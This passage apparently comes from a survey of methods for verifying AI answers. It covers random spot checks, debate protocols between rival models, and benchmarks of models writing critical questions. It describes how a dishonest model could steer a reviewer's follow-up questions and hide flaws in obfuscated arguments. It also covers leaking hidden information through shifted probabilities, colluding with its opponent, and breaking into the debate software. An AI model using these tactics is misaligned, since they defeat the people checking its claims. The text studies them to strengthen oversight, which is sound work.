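If the organiser gets only nine checks in ten right, the number of passes needed barely changes. But a good schedule has 66 chances to fail, so the guaranteed probability that it survives them all falls almost to zero. The model's errors also lower this probability. If the organiser is right 999 times in 1,000 but the model answers adequately only 99 times in 100, it drops from 0.94 to about 0.52.

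With only 20 requirements, the organiser would do better to check each one once. At c = 0.99, she would accept a bad schedule with probability at most 0.01, because she would have to misjudge a requirement that it breaks. She would accept a good schedule with probability at least 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Both figures are better than those from 60 random draws. Random draws repeat some requirements and miss others, so at δ = 0.05 they need about three checks per requirement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit would settle the claim if nobody made mistakes, and note that it needs its own error analysis.

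Their own schedule is larger. Ten sessions give 10 availability checks and 90 checks for clashes between pairs, or 100 requirements in all. At c = 0.9, an organiser who draws at random needs 332 passes to accept a schedule. If her budget is 20 rounds, she never accepts a false claim, but her review is useless because she rejects every schedule.

Random checks are more effective when a false claim would violate many requirements. If every bad schedule violated at least a quarter of the 20 requirements, 11 passes would be enough to accept a schedule. At c = 0.99, a good schedule would then be accepted with a probability of at least about 0.9.

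Repeating the whole review can also help. In the classical theory, the verifier can reduce its errors by running the protocol many times and accepting by majority vote, as Goldwasser and her co-authors remark in the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). At c = 0.99, the organiser could hold five reviews and accept the schedule if at least two succeed. This would limit false acceptance to about 2% and raise the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule to about 87%, but could require up to 300 checks. At c = 0.9, the bounds do not guarantee any benefit from repetition, because they allow a good schedule to succeed less often than a bad one.

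Repetition is dangerous, however, when the model revises its claim after each rejection. Suppose it keeps submitting new schedules, and every one has a conflict. Each review may accept its schedule with probability 0.05, so after 14 attempts the chance that a bad schedule has been accepted can exceed one half. The theorems cover a single review of a fixed claim and do not control errors across revisions. They therefore give no guarantee to a user who keeps asking a chatbot to fix its answer until nothing looks wrong.

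### Small checks or one large one

A review needs enough checks to limit the chance of accepting a false claim, but few enough to limit the chance of rejecting a true one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, each check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per round. If the reviewer tolerates a 10% chance of accepting a false claim and a 20% chance of rejecting a true one, any number of checks from 2 to 11 is acceptable, though in other cases no number is.

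Reliability also depends on how much effort the reviewer can give each check. Zhang and colleagues model it as

c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / r(ξ)).

Here e is the effort spent on the check, ξ is the reviewer's expertise and access to tools, and ℓ is the cognitive load, meaning how much the reviewer has to read and keep in mind. The function f rises or stays the same as effort and expertise increase. The function r does the same as expertise increases, so a given load causes fewer mistakes for an expert. Splitting a review into small checks lowers the load of each check but also leaves less effort for each one.

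They apply this model to a claim about matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The language model being questioned supplies a 20-by-20 matrix C and claims that it is the product of two others, A and B, in arithmetic modulo 101. The reviewer can check this exactly by multiplying A by B and comparing every entry with C. Alternatively, the reviewer can use a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The reviewer picks a random list t of 20 zeros and ones and asks the language model for Bt, A(Bt) and Ct. If the claim is true, A(Bt) and Ct are equal.

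If C is wrong, the two results disagree at least half the time. Where an entry of C differs from the true product, switching the corresponding item in t between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the results, so at most one of the two settings can make them agree. Each passed check therefore has q = 1/2, which is far better than 19/20, because it tests the whole claim at once.

Zhang and colleagues compare one exact check with five of Freivalds' checks under the same total effort. The targets are at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance.

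| Review | False acceptance at most | True acceptance at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact check, assumed load 0.20 | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five small checks, assumed loads 0.010 to 0.014 | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| One exact check, assumed load 0.10 | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

The exact check would catch every error if the reviewer always did it correctly. At the higher load, the reviewer does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, and a single check leaves no way to catch a mistake. With five weaker checks, one can catch an error that another misses. Five is the only number that works, because with four the reviewer accepts too many false claims, and with six, fewer than 90% of true ones.

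In the last row, halving the load of the exact check makes it meet both targets and give a better guarantee for true claims than the five small checks. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the assumed loads, which nobody has measured. The exact method takes 15,600 additions and multiplications, and the five small checks take 11,700, a quarter fewer. The assumed load falls by much more, from 0.20 to a total of 0.06. That may be right, since a count of operations is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a person, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Their formula also reaches its maximum at low effort, so a reviewer who spends a fifth of the effort on a check loses no reliability. The example proves that small checks can work better under the stated assumptions, but an organiser can't use it to predict whether they will work better in her own case.

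It also leaves open what the conversation contributes. The reviewer could run Freivalds' check on the finished matrix without asking the model anything, and the organiser could look up Lee's sessions herself. In both cases the model's answers save work, but the guarantee comes from the random choice and the comparison with something fixed. In the remainder example, by contrast, the verifier learns something from the prover's answers that it couldn't work out alone. Zhang and colleagues propose testing whether dialogue helps people by comparing a single large check, small checks of evidence laid out in advance, and small checks of evidence supplied on request. Their simulations used models in place of people.

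### Follow-up questions

Most people question an argument by following up on whatever sounded odd in the last answer, as a good cross-examiner does. This may well catch more errors than choosing questions at random, but it gives the respondent some control over the next question.

Suppose a model has detected that Lee's two sessions clash. Its answer might include a remark that the main hall has had a complicated day of bookings. The organiser then asks about the main hall, finds every record in order, and grows more confident with each pass. Her checks were genuine and she carried them out correctly, but the remark had steered her to a part of the schedule with no conflicts, so a bad schedule was certain to pass. For such questions q is 1, and a pass multiplies the evidence by 1, which leaves it unchanged.

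Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to mix follow-up questions with random ones, a method they call anchoring. In each round, the organiser uses a random check with a probability λ that she fixes before the round, and otherwise asks whatever she likes. If the random check exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, the limit for the mixture is

q = 1 − λρ.

The calculation assumes that her other questions never reveal a conflict. If one does, she rejects the schedule sooner, but a follow-up that passes doesn't count as additional evidence under the evidence rule. The model must not be able to tell whether she chose a question at random or out of suspicion. If it could, it might answer only the random questions carefully.

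Leaving room for follow-up questions means a claim must pass more checks before it is accepted. With 20 requirements and a perfect checker, asking a random question only half the time raises the number of passes required from 59 to 119. In the 100-requirement schedule, Zhang and colleagues ask a random question only one time in five, which raises the number from 332 to 1,663. To get a guarantee from a reasonable number of questions, an organiser needs random checks that are already strong.

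### Which arguments qualify

The theorems make several assumptions. The claim must be definitely true or definitely false, and the reviewer needs a known limit on how often a false claim passes a check. If that limit comes from drawing requirements at random from a list, the list must be complete, so that every false claim violates at least one requirement. The organiser must also write the list before the conversation, or the model could influence what she checks. Few arguments that people have with chatbots meet all these conditions.

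| Claim | Definitely true or false? | Complete set of checks? | Known chance of exposing an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule has no conflicts | Yes | Yes, the list of requirements | At least 1 in the number of requirements |
| C is the product of A and B | Yes | Yes, each check covers the whole claim | At least 1 in 2 |
| The guideline lists this dose for a child of this weight | Yes | Yes, one entry | Certain, if the parent reads the right entry |
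| Every sentence of a summary has support in the original | Usually, though "support" can be vague | Yes, the sentences | At least 1 in the number of sentences |
| The dose is safe for this child | Only with a precise meaning of "safe" | No | No |
| A program never crashes | Yes | Not in general | No |
| The town should close the road to cars | Disputed | No | No |

In the earlier guideline case, the parent can verify that the guideline lists the dose by looking at one entry. The dose may still be unsafe because of an allergy, another medicine or a mistake in the guideline, and no list covers every such risk. A parent who asked one of Walton's six questions about expert opinion at random could not count on exposing a false claim one time in six. Godden and Walton's account allows a bad argument to survive all six questions, so there is no known limit on how often false claims pass them.

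Rewording a claim so that the theorems apply to it can change what the reviewer has verified. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, can test a mathematical argument exactly, but the formal statement may not match the claim the user cared about. Checking that each sentence of a summary has support does not reveal what the summary left out. Zhang and colleagues exclude from their guarantees contested judgments, creative work, questions about people's preferences, and claims about how a program behaves on every input.

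The reviewer's reliability is harder to establish than the false-pass limit, because the value of c has to hold at every stage of the conversation and against any respondent, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that invites mistakes. For example, a model could cite Lee's two sessions correctly but give the time of one in another time zone. An average success rate from a study of reviewers wouldn't establish c, because reviewers could do well on average and still fail in the situations a dishonest model would try to create.

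A second model used as the questioner in place of a person can also err. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, points out that a model working near the limit of its own knowledge may reject good answers or miss flawed ones.

### Claims that rest on judgment

Some claims have a definite answer only because someone's judgment settles it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a long contract that a model drafted, where a lawyer's judgment determines whether each passage is correct. They treat the lawyer as an oracle, a source that a computation can consult without seeing how it reaches its answers. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they assume that the oracle's answers define what is correct, and they ask how few of those answers a verifier needs.

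In general, the verifier needs nearly all of the judgments. If the contract is good only when every passage is good, one bad passage changes the verdict, and a verifier that skips passages may skip that one. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient method works for every computation of this kind. Chen and colleagues avoid this limit by requiring the computation to be robust, meaning its outcome stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Spot checks then suffice, and the number of judgments required grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. For example, a verdict that most of the passages are well drafted would be robust if the majority were large.

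Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a careless lawyer, but is less effective against a dishonest model when every passage matters. If three lawyers judge each of 100 passages, two false answers about the same passage are enough to change the verdict, and a spot check of a few of the 300 answers would probably miss both.

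*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists the ways around the impossibility: an honest opponent who points out errors, a robust computation, or signed answers. With signed answers, the source attaches a digital signature that nobody else can forge, so the verifier can tell that an answer is genuine without consulting the source again. If the publisher of a medical guideline signed each entry, a model could no longer invent a table for children and pass it off as the publisher's, although the signature would not show that the dose in the table was right.

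## A rival model as cross-examiner: proofs and the problem of hidden flaws

A second model could be the honest opponent who points out errors, the first of those ways around the impossibility. The parent asking about a dose knows less than the respondent, tires sooner, and may be hoping for a yes. A second model of equal ability could know and check as much as the respondent, and developers could train it to find faults. The parent would then only have to decide which model won the argument.

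In the guideline case, if the respondent relied on the supplement for children, the rival could show a parent the publisher's notice withdrawing it. Even a parent who had never heard of either document could read that one page and see that the argument fails.

### One path through a large argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on a game of this kind. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say this claim has to be tested in each setting.

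The full case for an answer includes every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on, and may be far too long to read. A debate follows a single path through these objections and replies. If both sides choose their best moves, the side that the full case supports wins. A debater who drops one argument for another loses, because by switching the debater has conceded that the first argument failed.

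Counting primes shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She has to give separate counts for 1 to 50 and 51 to 100 that add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. If she says 15 and 11, Bob picks the second range, which contains only 10. Alice splits that range, Bob again picks a half with a false count, and after at most seven splits they disagree about a single number. If Alice claims that 57 is prime, the judge can divide it by 3. The judge only has to check a few additions and one number, and never counts the primes. A range up to a trillion would take only 40 splits.

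In general, an efficient judge who reads one model's proof can settle problems in the complexity class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. The same judge watching a debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, even if it would need an extremely long time.

The theorem assumes optimal play. Bob must always know which half contains a false count, and for a huge range that may take as much work as counting the primes. The proof therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

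With such powerful debaters, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe what they call cross-examination, although Bob doesn't ask any questions. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow. For a computation of about a million simple yes-or-no operations, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the location of the step, one for the disputed result, and two for the values Alice derived it from.

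### Questioning a copy

Other researchers use "cross-examination" in a sense closer to its courtroom meaning. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people argued about physics puzzles in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could avoid being caught by using a term in two senses.

Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and she has counted 5 twice. Whichever count Bob challenges, she says that its range includes 5.

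The remedy is to save a copy of Alice whenever she makes a statement. Bob can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and its answer can't depend on which part of the argument he went on to attack. The copy is in the position of Prakken's witness, who couldn't tell what the prosecutor was trying to show. If the copy answers that "between" includes both ends, Bob attacks the addition, because the ranges overlap. If "between" includes only the upper end, he attacks the second count, because 7 is the only prime left in that range. If it includes only the lower end, the first count is wrong. If different copies give conflicting answers, he shows the conflict to the judge. Nobody can copy a human debater, so one substitute was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

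Barnes and Christiano claim that questioning copies of a debater extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Alice could not show the judge such a proof, and in an ordinary debate she could change the unseen parts to suit each challenge. With copies, she has to answer questions about any part without knowing which part is being challenged, as if she had written the whole proof down in advance. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

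### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither side can find efficiently.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. Bob can use a test that proves it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X (apart from itself). Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if he could always tell which, he could find a factor by narrowing the range. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes.

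They also give a recipe that works for any false claim F:

1. Alice picks a statement S that both debaters consider 50% likely to be true.
2. She argues for F from two premises: S, and "if S, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these premises is false, and Bob can't tell which.
3. She defends each premise in the same way. For S, she picks another even-odds statement R and argues that R implies S, and that if R implies S, then S is true. If S is false, exactly one of these two is false. If S is true, both are true.
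4. She repeats this until every premise looks almost certain.

| Rounds of splitting | Premises | False premises | Chance that a given premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% |

After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 premises. Bob knows that the conclusion is false and that one premise must therefore be false, but he considers each premise 99.9% likely to be true. If the judge examines ten premises at random, the chance of finding the false one is about 1%. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to examine 973.

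An honest argument of the same length can look just like this one. Every premise the judge examines is true, and a dishonest Bob says there must be an error somewhere but he can't find it. A judge who trusts any argument in which nobody finds an error will accept the obfuscated one, but distrusting long arguments would mean rejecting the honest one too. High confidence in each premise doesn't help much either. If errors were independent, the judge could be 95% sure of the whole argument only if each premise had less than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being false.

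The honest debater could warn the judge that an argument looks contrived, but an expert may know this only from experience with many similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts would find the flaws.

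They conclude that a judge can rely on limited debaters only if the argument is short enough to search, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many errors. This lowers debate's complexity class from NEXP to MA, which is roughly the set of problems with a proof of manageable length that a randomised procedure can check.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her argument in enough detail that a person with enough time could check every step. Bob redoes the steps as she writes them and disputes the first one that is wrong, so he never has to search for a hidden error. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both do limited work. The honest debater can win even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, and the number of human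 judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

Human judgments vary, so one version of the protocol lets a step have a probability instead of a fixed answer. In a contract, for example, a step might ask whether a lawyer would find clause 14 consistent with clause 9. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the rounds of this version:

1. Alice reports the probability that the answer is yes, say 0.9.
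2. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, so neither can steer the result.
3. If the result is at most 0.9, the argument continues with "yes", and otherwise with "no".
4. If Bob thinks that Alice's estimate is wrong, he aborts the debate. The judge then collects human judgments on that step alone. Alice loses if their average is too far from her estimate, and Bob loses if it isn't.
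5. If Bob never aborts, the final answer of the argument stands.

The judge examines only one disputed step, but checking that step can take many judgments. The protocol requires 192 × d² × log 100 judgments, where d is 150 times K, and K measures how strongly changes in the judgments can shift the outcome. If K is 1, shifting every judgment by one percentage point shifts the outcome by at most one point, and the formula gives about 20 million judgments. Researchers seldom try to minimize the constants in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer.

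Writing everything down also limits which arguments Alice can use. If an argument splits a claim into 99 subclaims, splits each of those into 99, and does so once more, it has nearly a million parts at the lowest level. In the original form of debate, she would write out only the path that Bob chose.

### Giving each step a probability

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice can again leave most steps unwritten, but Bob has a different task. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

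Bob no longer has to locate the error. In the RSA example, he can give each of Alice's two statements a probability of 50%. Unless Alice knows something about the factors that he doesn't, she can't say which probability is too low. If neither side can find a flaw in the other's position, Bob wins. The proof shows that Bob doesn't need much more computation than Alice uses to find probabilities she can't tell from the true ones.

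However, Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by giving many subclaims slightly low probabilities. True claims are therefore certain to win only if Alice has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion stays the same under any small changes in its subclaims' probabilities. An argument that needs all of 1,024 premises isn't stable, because even if each premise has only a 0.1% chance of being false, it can be certain that at least one is false. An honest Alice who has no other argument will lose. An honest Bob can defeat false claims on average whether or not the argument is stable.

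The original proof contained an error. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others). The July 2026 revision uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

Even with the corrected proof, prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the practical problem. Nobody knows how many true claims have stable arguments, and Barnes and Christiano had already predicted that many important decisions would have no argument small or robust enough to verify. The guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't cover any particular question a user asks. The proof also shows that Bob has a winning strategy for each strategy Alice might use, but training still has to find it.

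Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove the last two weaknesses. In their protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few subclaims. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there.

Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would then reveal a false subclaim with a probability of at least 17/66, or about 26%. But if Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake could reverse the result, and Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive to error.

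Li and colleagues call the sensitivity of a split ρ, and show that Bob can choose his random picks so that he finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d layers of splitting, the probability is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three layers, the probability is at least 1 in 64, so 191 debates would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. Each debate needs a single human judgment, whereas checking all the parts would take nearly a million judgments. Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, not which of them are wrong.

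An honest Alice wins all 191 debates if the human judge is always right, but she would win them all only about 15% of the time if the judge made one mistake in every 100 judgments. The limited reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' analysis face the same difficulty.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn a human judgment is to ask for it. For example, a conclusion might require 1,024 separately judged premises, reached through ten rounds of splitting in two, with each split having a sensitivity of 2. By their bound, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, needs at least 922 judgments. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the entire argument. To do better, a protocol would need to use some information about how human judgments work.

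### When the verdict is right and the debate says more

A debater with the right answer can still choose which true things to say. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a model argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause, which nobody asked about. The rival model has no false statement to attack, and the judge forms a belief that the debate never tested. Similarly, a model could show a parent that a dose is safe by citing only studies of one brand.

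Holland and colleagues analyse a formal version of this problem in doubly-efficient debate. Alice knows the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question and shifts every probability she reports by a small amount Δ, up if the answer is yes and down if it is no. The debate's record then contains information about that answer, whether or not the judge notices it.

Alice faces a trade-off between winning and disclosing information. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob almost never has grounds to abort, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the argument itself ends in her favour. Over T steps, the information she discloses grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record contains a substantial share of what there was to learn. (The paper's discussion gives a rate of ΔT, which its theorem doesn't support.) With a larger Δ, she discloses more per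 step but is more likely to lose.

The effect appears to build slowly. With d = 150, the shift that is sure to go unpunished is about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The theorem also concerns shifted probabilities, so it doesn't measure how far a model could sway a judge by selecting evidence, as in the bridge case.

The proposed remedy is a consistency check, which lets Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single step. He can claim that Alice's last W estimates were too high, or too low, on average. A consistent shift is easier to detect over more steps, and the check detects shifts of 1/(d√W) or more. With a window of 256 steps, it can detect a shift as small as 1/(16d). When defending a true claim, Alice wins at least 60% of debates if she doesn't shift her estimates, but at most one in 150 if she shifts them by a detectable amount.

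The judge has to do more work as the window grows. The check detects only a shift in one direction, so Alice could evade it by alternating upward and downward shifts in a prearranged pattern. It also does not prevent her from choosing among true pieces of evidence.

### What Bob must be able and willing to do

| Protocol | What Bob must be able to do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Find a false part of any false claim | Unlimited computing power |
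| Debate with copies | The same, and ask copies the questions that expose a contradiction | Unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Redo each written step | Alice writes out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | Give probabilities that Alice can't fault | True claims need a stable argument |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Work out how the conclusion depends on the subclaims | True claims need an argument with low sensitivity |

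Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using the same trained network for both is an easy way to match them, but the two copies then have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the network hasn't learned that the publisher withdrew the supplement, neither debater will mention it.

Bob also needs a reward that makes him look for real faults. Suppose the honest estimate for a statement is 98%, and Alice claims 99.99%. If the reward goes to whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98 times in 100 by overstating her confidence. Barnes and Christiano therefore score probabilities with a rule that gives honest estimates the best average score. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could still go wrong. Both models could learn to be honest and, with no lies to expose,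 forget how to expose them. One could then start lying again and win for a while.

The proofs also rule out collusion, since one debater's loss is always the other's gain. Rewarding both models for seeming honest would remove that conflict, and they could agree on a consistent set of falsehoods. Irving and colleagues warn that a strong model might break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides always win. Collusion would matter most after training, when the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues calls for running doubly-efficient debates without human feedback and trusting Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

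Bob's silence supports the answer only if he would have found a flaw had there been one. When Alice writes out every step, Bob can redo them all, so the judge has some reason to expect that he would have found any flaw. When she leaves most steps unwritten, an honest Alice may be unable to convince the judge that Bob would have found a flaw, even if he would have.

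## How well models ask critical questions

The parent could have asked who wrote the guideline, whether the writers had expertise in medicines for children, and whether other guidelines gave the same dose. Even if all three answers had been reassuring, the argument would still have failed because the guideline covers only adults. Formal guarantees such as Prakken's theorem assume that someone raises the objection that matters. Researchers have measured how well models come up with critical questions, though mostly to help people think critically about what they read.

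### What makes a question useful

For *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) collected 220 passages of real argument from the 2016 US election debates, Reddit, the BBC programme *Moral Maze* and a discussion of airline policies. The average passage has about 740 characters and contains three argumentation schemes. For each passage, they filled in templates based on Walton's critical questions and had the language model Llama 3 70B suggest more. This gave them 4,976 questions, or about 22 per passage. Journalists and fact-checkers then decided whether each question could undermine the argument.

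*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the three labels with a passage about capitalism. The speaker says that a form of capitalism wasn't generating enough surpluses, and that money didn't flow into industry in the developed world because industry there wasn't making enough.

| Label | Meaning | Share of all questions | Example |
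|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | The answer could challenge an argument in the passage | 61% | "How is 'sufficient surpluses' defined, and how would one measure it?" |
| Unhelpful | The question is valid, but its answer is unlikely to challenge any argument | 23% | How does the speaker define "the developed world", and does that matter here? |
| Invalid | The question cannot challenge any argument in the passage | 16% | "Does this argument support Socialist policies?" |

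A question is invalid if it rests on faulty reasoning, has nothing to do with the passage, brings in new concepts, would fit any text, or isn't critical of anything the speaker argued.

Assigning the labels takes judgment. Two of the examples are requests for a definition, but only one is labeled useful, presumably because the argument depends on what a sufficient surplus is and hardly at all on which countries are developed. After three rounds of work on the guidelines, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

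### Marking new questions

A model under test writes new questions that nobody has labelled. Calvo Figueras and Agerri tried using other models to label such questions, but agreement between the models' labels and people's never exceeded a kappa of 0.1.

One example comes from a 2016 presidential debate. The moderator, Lester Holt, asked how to heal the racial divide and said that the share of Americans who call race relations bad was the highest in decades. One critical question asked whether data supported that statement. The annotators labelled it useful because the argument would be weaker without the data. Another asked whether there were historical precedents for bridging such divides. They labelled it invalid because it challenges nothing Holt said, and he could have asked it himself. Prometheus 2, a model that specialises in grading other models' output, labelled the first question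 unhelpful and the second useful. For about half of all the questions it graded, it chose "useful" when people had chosen another label.

Copying the label from an already labelled question that asks for the same information works better. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for these matches, its agreement with a person doing the same task had a kappa of 0.57, but about a third of the new questions had no match. Calvo Figueras and Agerri then added 1,326 questions that people had labelled for a competition, after which the method missed only about 5% of the useful questions. They also compared the copied labels with human labels for every question. Kappa was 0.41 when Claude did the matching and 0.48 with a simpler measure of text similarity. Annotators agreed with each other about as closely, so the method can compare models roughly but can't distinguish models that differ only slightly.

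Eleven models each wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. A model's score is the percentage of its questions that the evaluator marked as useful.

| Model | Average over three matching methods | With Claude as matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| o4-mini | 54.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 52.0 | 47.2 |
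| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 51.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 41.8 | 36.2 |

Within each family, the larger model did better, but the top models are too close to rank, and their order changes with the matcher. The scores are probably too low, because a question without a match counts as not useful. The test passages are also harder than the rest, with 43% of their labelled questions useful, compared with 67% elsewhere. All 11 models date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better.

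Many of the questions were formulaic. In half of theirs, the two Qwen models asked either how the speaker addresses some matter or what evidence the speaker gives for some claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also repeatedly asked for evidence, but chose better claims to ask about. Such questions, like the "why" move in a dialogue game, challenge only what the speaker has stated.

### Do ready-made questions help?

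Thirteen teams entered a 2025 competition, or shared task, on the same test passages. The organisers scored the questions by text similarity, then hand-labelled the unmatched ones from each team's best run. The winning entry, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), produced 69 useful questions out of 102 (67.6%). The runner-up produced 64, and the better of the organisers' baselines produced 54. Before the hand labelling, the winning entry had scored 50.0%, behind another team.

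In the winning entry, GPT-4o wrote eight questions for each passage. Four followed the passage's argumentation schemes, whose definitions and question templates were in the prompt, and the other four did not. GPT-4o then picked the best three. The same procedure with two small open models scored 36.3% before hand labelling.

Three of the four best teams used argumentation schemes, but the evidence that schemes help is mixed. Favero and colleagues tested four setups on passages from the public part of the data. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions, and Gemma 2 9B chose among them.

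| Help from schemes | Useful before selection | Useful after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| All relevant schemes in one prompt | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| A separate prompt for each scheme | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Questions written with and without schemes, pooled | 54.0% | 62.4% |

The templates did not improve the average question. The pooled set was more useful than the questions written without schemes only after the judge had chosen from it, and 81% of the judge's choices came from the prompt with schemes. The gain after selection was about 11 questions out of 237, which could be chance. *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025* (Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues, 2025) found no gain. Its model scored 0.72 on the public data with or without templates, and the templates often made the questions rigid. Templates seem more promising as a source of extra questions than as a replacement for the model's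 own.

Selecting the useful questions is a bigger problem. When Favero and colleagues picked three of the eight questions at random, 55.9% were useful. With Gemma 2 as the judge, the figure was 59.3%, and a perfect judge would have reached 93.5%. That last figure is high because when each question has a better than even chance of being useful, eight tries will usually produce at least three useful ones. Still, the small model could write useful questions, and its judge was only slightly better than random selection at picking them out.

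Other teams had some success with selecting questions. Kanadan and colleagues trained a small classifier on labelled questions and came fifth. El Baff, Opitz and Diallo (2025), in *CriticalBrew at CQs-Gen 2025*, had up to three copies of a model write questions and revise them after reflection or debate. Using more copies helped, but adding rounds or choosing the final three questions in more elaborate ways did not.

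A person with a limited number of rounds has to choose which of the eight questions to ask, while a questioner without that limit could ask them all.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Tdnguyen at CQs-Gen 2025*, found that many of the passages on which their systems did worst were long and covered several topics, while others were very short, ambiguous or emotionally charged. A common failure was to ask for a description instead of challenging the argument. Telling the model to reason step by step brought small gains on the public data, but the version that did best there did worst of their three submissions on the hidden test.

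### Counterexamples to definitions

A critic can also offer counterexamples. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested how well models do this with definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". One model instance describes a case that the definition gets wrong, another revises the definition to handle it, and the process repeats.

For example, the starting definition of a game was an activity done for fun. A model objected that a stressed professional may play poker without enjoying it, and poker is still a game. All the raters accepted this objection. A definition of "neighbour" required living close by, and the objection was that a rural family's nearest neighbours might live two miles away. The raters rejected this one; two miles can count as close in the countryside.

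Five people, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, rated 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5. The same model also rated them.

| Raters compared | Same verdict | Kappa |
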